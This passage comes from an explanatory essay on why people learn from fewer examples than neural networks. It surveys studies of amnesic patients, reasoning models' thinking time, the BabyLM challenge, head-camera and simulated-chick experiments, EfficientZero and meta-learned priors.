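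This result gives some support to a modest version of the component view, since adding a memory and feedback improved learning from one example. But the model first needed extensive training, and its connections don't change when it sees a clear picture, while Liu points out that a person's connections do. The model's learning from the picture is therefore closer to in-context learning than to a memory that lasts for months. Eric Oermann, one of the study's senior authors, said that no AI tool could yet learn from one example as people do. That claim is too broad, because neural networks had already outperformed people at matching a new handwritten character from one example.

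### The same learning with a damaged hippocampus

People with hippocampal damage shouldn't be able to learn from a clear picture if all one-shot learning depends on the hippocampus. Squire, Frascino and colleagues tested five such patients and 11 healthy people in *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering* (2021). The researchers included Biyu He, who later co-led the *Nature Communications* study. Each person saw 40 degraded pictures, half followed by the matching photograph and half by an unrelated one.

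The patients improved at naming the pictures as much as healthy people did. They still showed the full benefit more than five months later, although they had seen each picture only once. The researchers then used 40 new pictures to compare this improvement with ordinary memory.

| Test | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named before seeing the matching photograph | 35% | 29% |
| Named one day after seeing it | 59% | 47% |
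| Named one day after seeing an unrelated photograph | 32% | 24% |
| Correctly judged whether they had seen a degraded picture before, after seven days (guessing gives 50%) | 86% | 61% |

G.P., the patient with the most damage and the worst memory, improved more than the other four patients. Their hippocampi were 35% to 49% smaller than normal, so some of the remaining tissue may still have worked. But if the learning had depended on that tissue, G.P. should have done worst.

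Some evidence suggests that this learning also generalises. Giuliano, Heikurinen and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Object-Label Associations Following Rapid Perceptual Learning in Patients with Hippocampal Damage*, showed patients and healthy people three different degraded pictures from each category, such as three giraffes, along with their clear versions. One and seven days later, both groups were better at naming new degraded pictures from the same categories. They may have learned something about how giraffes look when degraded, but just having "giraffe" in mind as a possible answer could also have helped. The second explanation would fit better with the finding that rotating a picture reduces learning.

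These results, together with the one-trial learning in the mouse striatum, count against a single site for all one-shot learning. They are also a problem for the idea that the neocortex can change only slowly. However, the new information in this task fits well with what people already know. Everyone knew what a giraffe looks like and only had to learn that certain patches belonged to one. A small change in the connections might be enough for that, just as rats that already knew an arena could quickly learn where a new flavour was. The same patients did badly at learning pairs of unrelated words. Over three attempts at ten pairs, they averaged three correct answers out of 30, while healthy people averaged almost 25.

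## Deliberate reasoning in people and in language models

Someone who has seen the clear photograph recognises the giraffe without trying. Learning a card game or a point of grammar often takes more effort, because people have to stop and think about what an example means. If such thinking is how they learn from few examples, we need to know whether it requires a mechanism that a language-model-like system lacks.

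### Fast and slow thinking

Suppose you can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives you a better chance, 10% rather than 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) uses this example to explain the dual-process account of reasoning. In this account, a fast, effortless process, often called system 1, draws people to the large tray. They can work out the proportions using a slow, effortful process, system 2, but they tend to avoid the effort.

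Early studies supported this account. People who solved such problems took longer and scored higher on ability tests, and people did worse under time pressure or while memorising something else. Later, larger studies often found small effects or none. Dewey's commentary on De Neys's article describes another test, in which people answer as fast as they can and then get plenty of time to reconsider. Those who end up with the right answer often gave it the first time. De Neys concludes that fast thinking can produce many of the answers that theorists had credited only to slow thinking.

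His argument applies whether or not there are two separate systems. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the distinction, and regard the use of working memory and the ability to imagine hypothetical situations as the defining features of slow thinking. They quote opponents such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who hold that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and don't differ in kind.

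Slow thinking could also consist of many fast steps. Someone dividing 4,368 by 12 on paper first asks how often 12 goes into 43, knows the answer almost at once, writes it down and uses the remainder for the next step. If all deliberation works like this, one system does both fast and slow thinking, and mainly needs somewhere to keep intermediate results when thinking slowly. The multiple-demand network's activity during hard tasks fits either view.

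### How thinking gets more from an example

Suppose someone learning Turkish knows that *ev* means "house" and reads that *evler* means "houses". She guesses that *-ler* marks the plural, then tests the guess against her memory. She realizes that the greeting *iyi günler* means "good days", which fits. But she also remembers seeing *kitaplar* on a shop sign for books, so the ending must sometimes be *-lar*, perhaps depending on the vowel before it. She is right, and she needed only one new example because she used it to reinterpret two old ones.

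Learners often don't notice everything that an example rules out, and deliberation can help them notice more, though it can't extract information that the example doesn't contain. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* similarly proposes giving machines extra thinking time as a substitute for extra labelled data.

A learner can also recode what she has been told. If n people stand in order of height, n − 1 facts about neighbours settle all

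n(n − 1)/2

comparisons between them. With five people, four facts settle ten comparisons; with 20 people, 19 facts settle 190. Someone who remembers the facts separately may have to find and combine all of them to compare the tallest person with the shortest. Someone who has turned them into a ranked list only has to look at two positions.

### Han and McClelland's experiment

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) tested this kind of learning in people and language models. McClelland is one of the psychologists who proposed the theory of complementary learning systems.

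The researchers made up a ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by chess skill. They taught it through true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". Each of the four neighbouring pairs appeared in two statements, one with "better" and one with "worse", and always with the same name first. The test had 40 statements covering all ten pairs in both orders. In half of the rankings Einstein was above Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other half he was below.

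The researchers recruited 72 people online, who went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback after each answer and arithmetic questions in between. The human results cover only the 54 who were at least 80% correct in the last four rounds. The researchers also fine-tuned three models of about 70 billion parameters (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and one from DeepSeek) on the same statements. In a separate condition, they put the statements and their answers in the prompt without changing the weights.

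| | People | Fine-tuned models | Models with the statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to exceed 90% correct | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Correct at the end of learning | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct on the test, Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% | Lower than people |
| Correct on the test, Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% | Lower than people |

The fine-tuned models remembered the statements perfectly but could infer little from them. When the names appeared in the opposite order, they performed at chance. Eight of the 40 test statements came from the learning stage, so a learner who knew only those and guessed the rest would score 60%. By that standard, the models had generalised somewhat. They did best at comparing people at the top and bottom of the ranking, perhaps because those positions are easier to learn.

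After the test, participants reported how much they had kept an explicit ranking in mind, though nobody had told them to make one. The 37 who said they had relied heavily on a ranking during the test scored about ten percentage points higher than the other 17. They also took about the same time on every type of statement, whereas the others slowed down when they had to reverse a statement or combine several.

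Llama 3.1 could use a ranking too. When the researchers put the ranked list in its prompt and let it reason before answering, it got almost everything right. When it had only the separate statements, it hadn't used such a list, even when told to reason first.

The link between ranking and success is only a correlation based on self-reports, and people with better memories may find it easier to form a ranking. The researchers also excluded the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the statements. They warn that the learning speeds depend on their fine-tuning settings. People needed ten repetitions, so they weren't learning from one example either, but they were better than the fine-tuned models at drawing conclusions from each fact.

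All three models also predate reasoning models, which learn to work through problems in writing. A current reasoning model could very probably sort five names without help. Sorting them would improve its answers when the statements are in its prompt, but it wouldn't explain how to get the same benefit from fine-tuning, where people's advantage was largest.

### How developers train models to reason

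Earlier language models showed something like fast thinking. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* gave models 150 problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony that doubles every day takes 60 days to reach its full size, and the question is when it reached half that size. The tempting answer is 30 days and the correct one is 59. Early and small models mostly gave neither kind of answer. Larger models began to make the human mistake, which then disappeared in ChatGPT.

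Developers had noticed that models do much better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains how reinforcement learning encourages this. In a simplified version, training goes like this:

1. A pretrained model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each with its own steps and final answer.
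2. A program checks the final answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If the result is positive, it adjusts the weights to make that attempt's tokens more probable; if negative, less probable.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result become more common if they tend to lead to right answers, even though nobody has shown the model which steps to take.

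This is a slow way to learn, because a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Ordinary pretraining corrects the model at every token.

### Whether a predictor can learn to deliberate

Deliberation may not need a special kind of network. To build a reasoning model, developers start with a network that learned by predicting text, then adjust the same weights to teach it to reason. If the cortex is also a predictor, it might learn to deliberate in a similar way.

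One reply is that the loop, the scratchpad and the reward signal are additions, but they are not equally new. An ordinary language model already has the loop, because it reads each token it has written before producing the next. A brain that only predicted sights and sounds would need some way to feed its guesses back to itself, such as inner speech or mental images. The model's prompt serves as the scratchpad and keeps every written step exactly, while a person can hold only a few items in mind. That limit may be one reason people recode what they learn.

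Reward is the clearest addition, since a system that learns from it is no longer learning only by prediction. But much of what one system learns from reward can be passed on to another through prediction. In distillation, developers train a second model to predict the reasoning that a reward-trained model has written. People likewise learn to reason partly by following other people's arguments. Something may be lost in distillation, though. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, cite an experiment in which distilled models still wrote long chains of thought, but the correlation between the length of the chains and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

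A learner also has to decide when thinking is worth the time. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. The relationship was stronger in better players, which suggests that people learn some of this skill. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, researchers built a network with the ability to imagine a series of moves before it acted. The ability was built in, but the network learned when to use it, and its choices helped explain when people paused to think.

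A long chain of thought may also do less than it seems to. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a reasoning model skip its written thinking and make several attempts, which a program then checked. On one set of mathematical proofs, at least one attempt succeeded for 36.4% of problems, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full thinking, and the model used about a quarter as many tokens. Some of the benefit of deliberation may therefore come from trying several possibilities and checking them, if a reliable check exists. The model had already been trained to reason, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only to predict text would do as well.

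If we define a language-model-like system as one that learns only by prediction, then deliberate reasoning, as AI systems now acquire it, goes beyond such a system. But the additions to prediction are modest, and AI systems still need to pretrain on trillions of tokens. This kind of deliberation therefore can't fully explain why people need less data.

### Thinking time in people and models

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) compared how hard the same problems are for people and for a reasoning model, measured by how long people took to answer and how many tokens the model wrote before answering. According to MIT News, the published study used seven types of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids took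 the most.

Hu and Wang report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and at 0.97 across types. Within a type, reasoning length therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in response times. The correlation across types is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only seven averages.

Three groups of critics responded:

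- Vankov and colleagues changed a model's reasoning-effort setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that models wrote at length about "2 + 2", and suspected a learned habit of wordiness.
- Y. Hu argued that the written steps may help a model reach an answer without describing how it does so.
- Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike.

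De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that similar things make problems demanding for people and models, not that both use the same procedure.

Hu and Wang partly answer the first objection with their own experiment. They tested two open models from OpenAI on arithmetic that varied in difficulty, for example with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder type. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model matched this pattern. Changing the effort setting didn't affect the match with human times, but we can conclude little from this because it barely changed the length of the models' reasoning.

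Longer problems take people more time to read and may also make a model write more, which could by itself produce a correlation between human and model effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrected for problem length in problems about choosing the best explanation, and still found a clear relationship for one of OpenAI's open models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar match for decisions about moderating online content. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on 50 items with made-up words, although one model's effort rose with people's.

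People and models also differ in how long they spend on individual attempts. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) confirmed that both take longer on harder problems. But on the same problem, models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong.

These studies show that mostly the same problems are hard for people and models. Apart from the grid puzzles, few of the problems require learning anything new, so a close match does little to explain why people need fewer examples than models do.

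### Drawing conclusions from limited evidence

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons is special: it shows red 90% of the time, while the others each show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons between two and 15 times, with some unavailable on some turns, and then names the special one. A red result on the first press raises the probability that the pressed button is special from 25% to 37.5%, and a green result lowers it to about 6%.

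A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, roughly as many as the best models.

Among 19 open models, training regime accounted for 86% of the variation in success, while size alone accounted for 9%. The regimes differed in whether a model answered in a single token, wrote some reasoning without being asked to, or had been trained for extended reasoning. Adding size to training regime raised the figure only to 89%. One DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters lost 8 percentage points by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it had seen. Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters but was not trained for extended reasoning, lost about 24 points this way.

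This is evidence against relying on size alone, but only four of the 19 were reasoning models, and the groups differed in how much they could write as well as in their training. Comparing each model with itself avoids both problems. Eight reasoning models, including some that were not open, played at both low and high reasoning effort, and high effort cut the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models got more from the evidence by reasoning about it for longer. Between games with two presses and games with 15, success rose by 40 points with extended reasoning, but by only about 3 points for models that answered in a single token.

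People and models lost games for different reasons.

| | Points lost by pressing less useful buttons | Points lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People were better than the models at choosing what to look at, but worse at working out what it meant. Choosing good evidence can reduce how much a learner needs, so this could be part of the human advantage. But the instructions listed the four possibilities for every player, whereas someone learning a new rule in ordinary life usually has to think of the possibilities first.

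### Solving a problem and learning from it

As with other in-context learning, a reasoning model loses whatever it works out while answering once the text is no longer in its context. Training with rewards changes the weights, but it slowly strengthens habits that help with many problems and doesn't store the conclusion of any one line of thought.

People can remember what they work out. A child who adds eight and five on her fingers soon remembers the answer without counting. In Han and McClelland's experiment, the people who made rankings could still use them after 20 arithmetic questions, though nobody tested them days later. But reasoning alone doesn't produce lasting knowledge in people either. H.M., who had lost much of his hippocampus, could think well enough to hold a conversation but later remembered nothing of it.

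Han and McClelland therefore suggest modelling human learning as a reasoning network with a separate memory store. The network retrieves past events from the store, reasons over them and saves the result. Their proposal is a version of the component view in which the components are a durable memory and a habit of using it.

Another possibility is to train the model on its own conclusions. In the chess task, it could work out the ranking from the eight statements, write out all 40 test statements with their answers, and train on those. Its weights would still change slowly, but it would need fewer outside examples because it would have produced most of them by reasoning.

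## Models trained on human-sized amounts of experience

People and language models differ in both their experience and how they learn, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Researchers can largely remove the difference in experience by training a model on about as much text, video or play as a child, an animal or a human player gets. They can then change the model and see what helps it learn. This is the fairest test available of the component, scale and prior-knowledge views, although no model gets exactly the experience a child does.

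In these experiments, a success is more informative than a failure. If an ordinary network learns grammar from as many words as a child hears, then learning grammar doesn't require anything the network lacks. But if it fails, a better network might still succeed.

Inductive bias also matters most when data is scarce. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text depends heavily on its design, training method and starting weights. This dependence is a drawback when the goal is a neutral model of adult readers, but it is useful here because the dispute is about which learner gets the most from little data.

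### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, language researchers have run an annual competition called BabyLM. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has heard 6 million to 60 million words. The organisers supply transcripts of speech addressed to children, children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple Wikipedia articles, but entrants may use other text.

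Models usually read this text several times. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model may read, counting repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic for a child.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compare results from several years:

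| Learner | Words of training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One adult | | About 90% |
| Twenty adults, combined | | 96% |

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel trained it partly to predict the next token, as usual, and partly to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Different words can be hidden each time the model returns to a sentence, so it has new predictions to make from the same text. This may be why it learns more from the text than GPT-2 does. It isn't quite a language-model-like system, though, because it uses later words to work out earlier ones. A child can't hear the rest of a sentence in advance, but she can reconsider a word once the sentence is over.

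In the 2025 round, the most successful entries also changed the training task or the network's design. One learned to restore text with varying amounts missing, another focused its training on the words it predicted worst, and a third split its processing among specialised subnetworks. The most popular idea was a curriculum, usually moving from simple sentences to harder ones. Fixed curricula have not brought consistent gains, even though children's input also becomes more complex with age.

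No entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tests, and the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored slightly higher than GPT-BERT, 58.3 to 57.3. Entrants who used more computing power didn't reliably do better in either track.

Some of the models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on far more text. So the grammar that BLiMP tests doesn't take trillions of words to learn. Even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of each task, the small models did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

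### The 2026 round

For 2026, the organisers added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which they announced in February in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). They published their analysis of the previous round at a workshop in November. The evidence for this round so far comes from entrants' papers and from the leaderboard as it stood on various dates, so the rankings may have changed.

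One entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), tests the idea that children come to language able to learn relations separately from the things related. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old babies syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The babies could later tell that pattern from another when the syllables were new, so they had apparently learned the relation between the syllables separately from the sounds. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a process called attention passes the features of one word to another. The entry adds attention units that pass on only how two words relate, with a label for where the information came from.

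Trained on 10 million words, this network did better on BLiMP than standard networks matched to it. It improved most on subject-verb agreement and on the rules about which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. Devoting more of the network to relations brought no further improvement. The researchers' best entry in the 100-million-word track, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, ranked sixth of 55 when they wrote the paper. These results support the idea that a suitable inductive bias reduces the data a model needs, though not by enough to put this network ahead of every other design.

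Other entries give mixed evidence on the scale view. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-parameter network that uses extra computation to make up for its small size. After training on 10 million words, it scored 71.2% on BLiMP. The organisers' version of GPT-BERT that mostly predicts the next word scored 71.7% with 31 million parameters, while their GPT-2 scored 65.2% with 124 million. GPT-2's extra parameters didn't compensate for a less suitable method. But this GPT-2 had no special settings to stop a large network from memorising a small text, and Kim and colleagues found that such settings were necessary before size would help.

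In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) did benefit from a larger model. They also had it read single characters instead of pieces of words, and trained it on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Their entry scored 11 points above its baseline and led the multilingual track when they submitted it. However, the large language model had trained on much more language than a child encounters. Their model may have benefited from that extra training through better-chosen sentences, so the experiment isn't a clean test of learning from little data.

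Progress on grammar has not been steady either. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, lower than GPT-BERT's 86% from two years earlier. However, the round was still open, and developers could train the 2024 models on the same text as many times as they liked.

### Which abilities appear at this scale

Models trained on 10 million words learn some grammar but almost none of the other things in the competition's tests. *Looped GPT-BERT* gives these results for two of them, as of July 2026:

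| Test | GPT-2 | Looped GPT-BERT | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 65% | 71% | 50% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Applying what is true of a category to its members | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Keeping track of which objects are in which box | 19% | 16% | 20% |

Training on ten times as much text improves a model's knowledge of the world only slightly. In 2025, scores on the test of this knowledge stayed below 60% in every track. A four-year-old has learned that cups fall by dropping them, while a text-only model has to learn such facts from text written by people who take them for granted. The low scores may therefore be due more to the kind of data the models were trained on than to how they learn.

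The models are also slow to apply word endings to new words. Charpentier and colleagues tested them on the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", comparing their preferences with people's. Scores didn't change over the first 10 million to 50 million words of training, then began to rise. Another study in the 2025 round found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the expectations of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

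In-context learning barely develops either. The organisers wanted to give the models tasks through prompts, which would have taken less compute than fine-tuning, but found that the models couldn't use prompts reliably. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning formed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. A child can follow a new rule in a game after hearing far fewer words than that. This is better evidence that the learners themselves differ than a low score on world knowledge is, because using an example in the text doesn't depend on physical experience of the world.

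Models trained on human-sized amounts of experience also fail to learn some rules of grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front and ask "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might instead move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Both rules work for "The dog can swim", so most of what a child hears fits both. Linguists have long argued that children must therefore start with an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure.

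In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of network on transcripts of speech to children and found that neither reliably learned the structural rule for forming questions. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 was also hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether it trained on 10 million words or 50 million. They use an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by age five, when their grammar is largely adult-like.

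Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models leave open whether a learner can acquire grammar from a child's input without an inborn bias towards it. The networks' difficulty with questions fits the prior-knowledge view well, since the learner has to choose between rules that fit the same data. But the networks also lacked context. A child can usually see what a parent's question is about, and knowing what a sentence means helps to reveal which words belong together.

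Bazin and colleagues also find that training a model on speech to children rather than Wikipedia makes little consistent difference. They take this as a sign that children and models learn differently, because the kind of speech children hear ought to affect a good model of a child. The inference is uncertain, since psychologists disagree about how much children need speech directed at them. Children in some communities hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

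### Word meanings from one child's recordings

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in which they trained a neural network on some of what one child both saw and heard. The child had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours a month between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, and paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

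One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training then made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance came from the same moment and less alike if they didn't, a method called contrastive learning. When a parent says "Do you want the ball?", the frame may also show a rug, a chair and a foot. But across many moments, balls appear with the word "ball" more often than rugs do. Amnesic patients learned made-up words from the same kind of clue.

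To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the same child's recordings. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6% of the time; guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images with captions, scored 66.7%. A version of the researchers' network trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances scored only 26.7%, so the original had learned from words and objects appearing together.

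The network started with no knowledge of objects and no expectation that words name whole things, so a learner can link some common nouns to what they refer to without being born with either. But the network had little success beyond the child's own surroundings. With pictures of 64 kinds of object on a white background, it was right only 34.7% of the time. It was also trained on the same recordings repeatedly, and people had already transcribed the speech into separate words, which a baby has to pick out of the sound herself.

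The network learned slowly from many examples, so it doesn't explain how a two-year-old can pick out the right object for a word she has just heard. But this kind of learning may help explain how she gets the vocabulary that makes such guesses possible. The network also received about a hundredth of the child's experience, so its mistakes may be due more to limited data than to a missing mechanism.

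### Raising networks like newborn chicks

Researchers can control an animal's experience much more strictly than a child's. Justin Wood raised newly hatched chicks in white chambers where the only object was a slowly rotating picture on a screen, with a different shape and colour on each side. The chicks still learned to recognise things by shape. This looks like strong evidence for inborn knowledge, because it seems unlikely that an animal could learn what shape is from a single object.

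To find out whether a network could, Wood and his colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. In a 2023 study, transformers trained on views from this virtual chamber learned to recognise a familiar object from new angles, as chicks do. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (December 2025), Pandey, Wood and Wood asked whether such networks would also sort new objects by shape.

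A simulated chick wandered around the chamber, turning its head and collecting 80,000 images at ten per second, or a little over two hours of viewing. The networks learned by contrast, as Vong's did, but the contrast was based on when the images were collected. Training made a network's representations of images more alike if the images came from the same 0.3 seconds, and less alike otherwise. Successive views of an object differ slightly, so the network had to learn what stays the same.

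Untrained networks treated objects of the same colour as similar. After training, the three larger networks, with 17 million to 59 million parameters, grouped objects by shape. The smallest, with about 6 million, did not. Pandey and colleagues then removed parts of the experience:

- When they shuffled the images, so that successive views no longer belonged together, no network learned shape.
- When the simulated chick kept its head still, or jumped from place to place without seeing the views in between, the networks learned shape only partly.
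- When it could move only from side to side, one size of network still learned shape in four of ten further attempts, compared with nine of ten with free movement.

They also trained convolutional networks, an older design for images with built-in assumptions, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. These networks learned shape in every condition except the shuffled one. Their built-in knowledge about space made up for less varied views, as the prior-knowledge view predicts.

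The transformers also had help from altered training images. The researchers blurred, cropped or flipped the images, turned some grey and changed the colours of others. Without these changes, networks trained on video from people's head cameras kept sorting objects by colour. Only turning images grey and changing their colours made a real difference. Training a network to treat a red object and its grey copy as the same thing comes close to training it to ignore colour.

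Pandey and colleagues answer that the eye may do something similar. In people, the cells that detect colour are concentrated at the centre of the retina, so an object loses much of its colour as it moves towards the edge of vision. They filtered the head-camera video this way and changed nothing else. With a simple filter, the larger networks learned shape only when the coloured area was about as small as in a human eye, but with a more realistic artificial retina they also learned it when the area was larger.

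This shows how a small inherited feature can direct learning without containing any knowledge of shape. It may not explain how chicks learn, though, because the test used human video and a human type of retina, and chickens have colour-detecting cells across most of their retinas. The simulated chick also explored far more systematically than a real one might. Still, the experiments weaken the argument that learning so much from one object requires inborn knowledge of shapes. A chick that sees one object for two hours gets tens of thousands of different views of it, even if the object is counted as a single example.

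### Learning a game inside a model of it

Atari games allow a direct comparison between a network's playing time and a person's. In a common test with 26 games, a program may take 100,000 actions in each one. The program repeats each action for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is slightly less than two hours of play. The human baseline comes from a games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. Researchers convert the scores with

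human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

so 0 means no better than pressing buttons at random and 1 means as good as the tester.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The median is the better guide, because a few games in which a program does many times better than a person can raise the mean a great deal. It shows that the program beat the tester in more than half the games. It learns like this:

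1. One network turns the latest frames into a compact description of the situation.
2. A second network takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the next description and any reward.
3. A third network estimates which actions look promising and how many points are likely to follow.
4. Before each move, the program uses these networks to try out several sequences of actions in imagination, spending most of its effort on the better ones.
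5. It makes a move, stores what happened, and later trains all the networks on stored moments. The third network learns to propose the moves that the search preferred, so its first guesses improve.

The second network is a world model. It learns by predicting how the first network will describe the next frames, and training compares each prediction with the description the first network produces from the actual frames. When EfficientZero's developers removed this comparison from the original version in 2021, its mean score fell by more than half. Without the comparison, the program would have to learn about the game mainly from rewards, which are far less frequent than frames.

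EfficientZero V2 matches the tester's practice time even though it starts each game with random weights, and so with no prior information about ladders or enemies. This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks necessarily need far more experience than people. It is weaker evidence about language-model-like systems because the program, unlike them, searches through possible moves and repeatedly returns to an exact record of past play. That record does part of the job that the theory of complementary learning systems assigns to the hippocampus.

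The program does badly when rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find them. In Private Eye, where a detective searches a city for clues and stolen goods, the human tester scored almost 70,000, while programs limited to two hours of play typically score about 100. The 26 games leave out Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards and pick up a key before scoring anything. Someone who has never played it still expects the key to be useful and can plan to reach it, but a program without that expectation has no goal to plan towards, even if it has a good model of the room.

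A separate copy of the program has to learn each game, and what it learns doesn't help with the next game. In this respect, the program is still far from Byrnes's teenager learning to drive.

### Giving a network prior knowledge without more human text

One way to install a prior is to turn it into a network's starting weights. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in a study published in 2025. They began with a Bayesian model that prefers languages built from simple rules, such as repeating a part or placing one part inside another. They then used meta-learning:

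1. A program picks an artificial language at random, with simple ones more likely, and produces some sentences in it.
2. A copy of the network learns from a few of the sentences and is tested on others.
3. The program adjusts the original starting weights so that the next copy will do better after the same amount of learning.
4. It repeats this with thousands of other languages.

The resulting network has not been trained on English, but its starting weights favour the same kinds of rule as the Bayesian model. It learned new artificial languages from a few examples about as well as the Bayesian model did, and it took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model could take days. An ordinary network of the same design needed far more examples.

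The gain was small on real language. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on under ten million words of English spoken to children. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 19.75 for the ordinary network and 19.66 for the one with the prior, a difference of about half of one per cent. The network with the prior also did better on sentences that nest a structure inside another of the same kind. The prior helped greatly when the new language resembled the ones it came from, but very little when the learner also had to pick up thousands of words and what people tend to talk about.

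Dan Lee and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2026. They first trained a language model on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at each step according to a rule about their neighbours. A small random network generates each rule, so a computer can produce an unlimited supply of them. The model predicts each grid's next step. Since the rule is new each time, the model has to work it out from the steps so far. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

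After training on only 164 million tokens of this synthetic data, the model predicted text up to 6% better and reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times faster. It improved more than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which suggests that the model had learned general ways to relate parts of a sequence. These gains close only a tiny part of the gap between people and large models.

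A prior can also be small enough to fit in a genome. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, called an activation function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, let several networks learn the best shape for two such curves on one set of data, then gave only the curves to new networks with random weights. The two curves take 128 numbers to describe, which is 4,096 bits even at 32 bits per number. The human genome holds 6 billion bits.

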